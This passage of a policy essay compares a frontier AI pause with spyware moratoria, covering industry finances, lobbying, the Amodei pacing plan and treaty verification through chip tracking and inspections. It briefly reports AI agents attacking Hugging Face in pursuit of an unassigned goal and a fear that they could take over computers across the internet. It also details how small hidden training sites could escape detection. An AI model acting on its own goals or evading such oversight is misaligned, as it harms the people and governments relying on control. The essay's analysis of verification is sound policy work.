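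OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). This figure comes from a person familiar with the company's finances, so it is less certain than Anthropic's. Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with either, because AI is built into products that Google would sell anyway.

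| Company | Revenue | Future spending | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $895.4 billion committed, mostly for computing and infrastructure | $1.4 trillion sought in its stock market listing |
| OpenAI | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $856 billion planned for computing | $1.25 trillion in a funding round |
| NSO | Roughly $60 million a quarter in 2020 | Not published | About $1 billion in a 2019 buyout |

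Anthropic has committed to its spending by contract, while OpenAI's figure is a plan from a July presentation to investors, which Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI can therefore change its spending more easily than Anthropic can.

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it needs to keep growing quickly to pay for them. It also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Nolan reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A halt that stopped its growth would leave it with obligations it took on expecting to sell much more.

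### Stopping alone and stopping together

How much a company would lose depends on what has to stop. Kaye's moratorium covered sales, so it would have cut off a vendor's income. Most proposals for a frontier AI pause would stop the training of new models but let companies keep selling the ones they have.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory earns $16 billion a quarter and spends $6 billion training new models. If it stops training while its rivals continue, it saves the $6 billion but loses 25% of its remaining revenue each quarter to rivals with better models. Its revenue falls to $12 billion after one quarter and $9 billion after two. By then it is giving up $7 billion a quarter to save $6 billion, and the losses keep growing.

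If every competitor also pauses, customers have no better model to switch to, so the laboratory keeps its $16 billion and saves the $6 billion. A common pause could therefore be more profitable in the short run than continuing to race.

This is one reason a company can sincerely support a pause for everyone but refuse to pause alone. It also invites suspicion, because companies that agree to spend less on improving their products can look like a cartel. American competition law restricts such agreements, so the companies may need the government's permission to coordinate.

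The example leaves out the investors who valued these companies at more than a trillion dollars because they expected much better models. It also leaves out the companies that sell chips, computing power and electricity to the labs. These suppliers would lose sales in a joint pause without saving any training costs. The strongest commercial opposition to a pause may therefore come from companies that do not build frontier models.

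### Lobbying and election money in 2026

American AI companies have been spending more on lobbying. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in previous years. Meta then spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

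These sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue for the half-year on lobbying. The totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centres and taxes, so they do not measure opposition to a pause.

Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors before the November midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The rest went to groups that do not disclose their donors.

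The donors disagreed about regulation, so not all of the sum was spent against it. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

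The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It also reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

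The industry's spending was less successful in November. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it opposes Leading the Future and is not a neutral source. Republicans did badly overall that year, so the losses do not show that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money. They do suggest that spending alone cannot get the industry the Congress it wants.

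### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September 2026 the head of one of these companies asked for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of AI agents could do in pursuit of a goal nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet.

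He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some forms of this are "legally challenging" and need government support.
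3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wanted governments to require the same of its competitors, so in this respect he was not offering self-regulation as a substitute for law. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a company could follow the plan without ever stopping training. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

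His competitors, including Altman, Musk and Google's leadership, quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They also wrote that competitive pressure discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

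President Trump played down the idea of a slowdown even after these endorsements, citing the race with China, which would remain even if every American laboratory asked for a pause. This suggests that opposition from the leading laboratories was not the main obstacle. The evidence is imperfect, however, because the laboratories' leaders had endorsed pacing rather than a halt, and their investors and suppliers had endorsed neither.

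### The December condition

On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. The News International reported that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, and that Beijing gave a noncommittal reply. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try".

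Anthropic had already stated this condition in June, when it said that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). By December, Amodei also doubted that a pause agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls, and limits on distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Democracies would slow their own companies through regulation and slow China's by restricting what those companies could buy or copy. He also expected China to limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

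Export controls and limits on distillation would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Anthropic would lose less from the slowdown Amodei prefers than from a pause, though that does not make these measures bad policy.

Acting alone, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If it finishes a model every ten weeks, the wait adds at most a fifth to the time between models.

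### Whether the pledges can survive competition

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he adds that even leaders who sincerely want to slow down face pressure from the stock market, where AI shares fell after the September announcements. He cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably hurt the whole economy. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) points to other forces that still favour acceleration.

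Martin's GDP figure is the best argument that industry size could become the main obstacle to a frontier AI pause, though it never was for a spyware moratorium. A government would worry about a recession even without lobbying. But size alone has not protected the companies so far. Anthropic was earning $11.6 billion a quarter when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June. That order was brief and affected only one company, though, so it cost much less than a general pause would.

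Going public may have changed Anthropic's incentives less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial interest elects a majority of the board. Shareholders would therefore struggle to force the company to race. These arrangements allow Anthropic's leaders to slow down but do not require them to.

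Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was the speed of this same process. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from hosting evaluators, Anthropic will not pace its development unless the rest of the industry does.

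OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is similarly weak evidence of restraint. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay it, and The Straits Times reported in November that it would not happen before 2027. Meanwhile, the company was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the delay need not slow its research.

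## Whether a breach could be detected

Like Amodei, most governments would probably want a pause to be verifiable, because the worst outcome for them is to stop while a rival secretly continues. Verification also helps a state that complies, because otherwise its rivals would have only its word that it had stopped.

An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance its rival is cheating. If its inspectors detect 90% of breaches, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%, but if they detect only 5%, the chance falls only to about 19%.

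Patrols could spot driftnet vessels from the air. Spyware is much harder to observe, and frontier AI is somewhere in between.

### What inspectors could see of surveillance

A vendor can copy spyware at almost no cost and deliver it without a shipment for customs officers to open. The software runs in secret, and Ní Aoláin warned that it can alter or erase its own tracks. Most targets do not know about it or have only partial evidence. Forensic examiners can sometimes find signs of an infection, but they need the phone and a reason to look at it. Inspectors would need to know who was responsible to prove a breach, but examiners may be unable to tell, and Apple's warnings to targets do not identify the attacker.

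A halt on selling spyware would be easier to check than a halt on using it. Vendors have contracts, bank accounts, employees and often export licences, so an inspector with access to their offices could probably tell whether they were still selling. But inspecting vendors would not reveal spyware that a government writes for itself.

Inspectors can easily see cameras, but they can't tell by looking whether police use them for facial recognition. One camera may only record the street, while an identical one feeds a program that compares every face with a watchlist. That program can run in another building, and police can also search the recordings later. To check a halt on facial recognition, an inspector would need to see the police force's computers, purchase records and search logs. A national data protection authority might get that access, but few governments would give it to foreign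 inspectors.

### Ní Aoláin's proposals

In 2023 Ní Aoláin drafted a set of treaty commitments that would make spyware leave evidence. She did not rule out a complete ban, and thought states could develop these rules while a moratorium was in force. States would have two years from signing to write the commitments into national law. The system would then work as follows:

1. Each state forbids companies based there to make or sell spyware unless it keeps a permanent record that nobody can edit. The record shows what the user did, when, and who did it, including any changes to the target's data.
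2. The record also identifies the company that made the tool and the customer that bought it.
3. People who can show that they were probably targeted may sue the company in its home country. The judge uses the identifier to trace the tool and orders disclosure of the record.
4. The company must prove that there was no tangible risk of the buyer using the tool to violate human rights. A promise from the buyer is not enough. If the company fails, the victim can get compensation.
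5. All member states impose the same duties, and their companies may not sell spyware to the agencies of any state outside the treaty.

The permanent record would be most useful after the fact, when a judge could compare it with the warrant to see whether officers had collected more than they were allowed to. It would also show whether anyone had planted files on the phone. The UN human rights office warned in 2022 that spyware lets its users forge evidence. But the record would not help in cases that nobody brings to court, including those of people who never suspect they were targets. It also would not cover tools that governments make themselves, since the duties apply only to companies.

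The identifier would supply the name missing from Apple's warnings, but it would point to the original customer, which may not be the agency that used the tool. If that customer is a foreign government, the judge may be unable to make it cooperate, because national courts generally cannot try foreign states. The exceptions are mainly for physical injury. In 2022 the High Court in London let Ghanem al-Masarir's spyware claim against Saudi Arabia go ahead.

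The ban on selling to outsiders would be simpler to check, because a contract with a non-member's agency would be a breach whatever the agency did with the tool. It would also give governments a reason to join, since those outside would lose access to members' vendors. Surveillance agreements otherwise offer governments little in return for joining. But the incentive would be weak if important exporters stayed out. Ní Aoláin regretted that China, Israel and Singapore do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control group of 42 states.

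Her system is better suited to supervising lawful use than to checking a halt. Inspectors should find no records of use during a complete halt, but they would also find none if a government were using a tool that kept no records.

### The hardware behind frontier AI

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore start tracking chips at the factory.

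Researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think a more thorough search could trace all but about a million. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

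*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips, check what they are doing and test the resulting models. The simplest way to track chips is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This would catch declared chips leaving the building, but would not find undeclared chips.

Governments could also locate future chips by timing their replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before governments can trust the replies.

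To check what known chips are doing, inspectors could ask a data centre for a log of its work, then rerun some of the jobs and compare the results. This would catch false entries, but it requires a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could leave some chip time unexplained, as long as it was too little for a forbidden training run. But that margin can be small. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s at the speed they assume. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them.

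Another method is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Training a model needs much more of this traffic than answering users' questions with a finished one, so a strict limit would make large-scale training inefficient but still let companies serve users. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any of the company's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising options because it probably needs only minor changes to existing technology.

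*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related method that gathers evidence of how a cluster was used by examining the data going in and out. The method does not try to find undeclared chips.

Governments may also want to test each other's models. Some chips have a secure area that could run only code both sides had approved. This would help show that the tested model was the one in use, without revealing how it worked. But tests of AI models are still unreliable, so the model in use could pass and still be dangerous.

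Whistleblowers and interviews could expose many kinds of breach and need no new technology. Most of the other methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that until those methods are ready, governments can often compensate by giving inspectors more physical access.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also sets a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that exist when it takes effect. People can already download many of these models, so the treaty could not take them away, but it could stop anyone from improving them much.

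The treaty would rely mainly on controlling chips. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would update their lists of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

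Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, but they would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

A developer would submit its code and data before any training run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

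The draft also restricts research that would improve AI chips, make training possible outside monitored facilities, or make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to supervise. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

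If a government suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the governing council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, its first members, could each block an inspection on their own territory. The draft partly offsets this by letting both countries keep gathering their own intelligence.

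A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could sabotage, seize or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never joined, so a false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed breach. The other members would agree not to treat these actions as aggression.

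A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They concluded that governments could probably monitor declared chips and track new ones, but would struggle to find hidden chips as breaches came to require fewer of them. The table combines their assessment with estimates by Scher and colleagues.

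| Site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What inspectors could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large power supply and cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers that are unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Nothing distinctive from outside |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive from outside; perhaps sales records or an informant |

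The threshold of around 10,000 H100s comes largely from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public study, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

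A low limit on training is therefore harder to enforce. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. If the limit were 100 times higher, the same site would need more than three years to break it, but the treaty would allow much more capable models.

Better training methods would make any limit harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, so its training site would go from being hard to hide to being small enough that satellites might miss it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. The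 yearly trend comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and progress may be faster now that AI does more of it. If the trend continues, training sites will eventually be too small for inspectors to find.

### Research that leaves little trace

Research is harder to monitor than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and the treaty would not require their owners to declare them.

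Scher lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research, in four groups:

- **Covert projects:** eight measures, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants.
- **Declared organisations:** twelve measures, including resident auditors and AI systems that check a company's code for forbidden research.
- **Declared chips:** five measures, including reviews of training runs and of the questions that users put to AI models.
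- **Non-proliferation:** three measures to keep research-capable AI, algorithms and data from spreading.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. Whistleblowers could be paid, as in the United States, where a financial regulator has given more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported violations. International search warrants could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country cannot refuse a short-notice inspection. That rule is stricter than the draft treaty, although no government has ever requested such an inspection.

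For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks that would alert a human inspector only to suspicious results. Auditors could also work inside the companies, much like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978.

Inspectors might also catch secret research when somebody tried to use it. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If they used a monitored data centre, inspectors could search the code for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would not work if the researchers had a secret site large enough for these tests.

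Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI can do most of the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people, perhaps from a pool of a few tens of thousands worldwide, and any of those it employs might reveal it. A project run mostly by AI would need chips but far fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher is also unsure how well countries could verify limits on research.

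The checks could include monitoring software on researchers' computers, searches of their files and surveillance of their communications. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, a risk that the UN's human rights experts would recognise.

### Which halt would be easier to check

A halt on large-scale AI training would be easier to check than a halt on spyware. Inspectors can look for power lines, cooling equipment and chips, which come from a few factories, and a small violation takes a long time to become a large one. Spyware has no minimum size, since one copy on one phone is already a breach. Facial recognition is easier to check than spyware if inspectors can enter police premises, because the cameras visible from the street don't show whether the software is in use.

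This advantage depends on dangerous models still needing thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies still making those chips, and governments letting inspectors into data centres. It shrinks if training becomes much cheaper. Breaches of a halt on AI research would already be closer to spyware breaches in how hard they are to detect, because inspectors would depend heavily on informants and intelligence.

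Better inspections would probably not have saved the surveillance moratoria, because governments had little to gain from each other's restraint. Inspections matter more for frontier AI and would have to be much more reliable. A spyware treaty could still protect many people if inspectors missed one breach in five. Scher and colleagues believe that a single secret project could lead to human extinction, and a government that agreed could not accept that failure rate.
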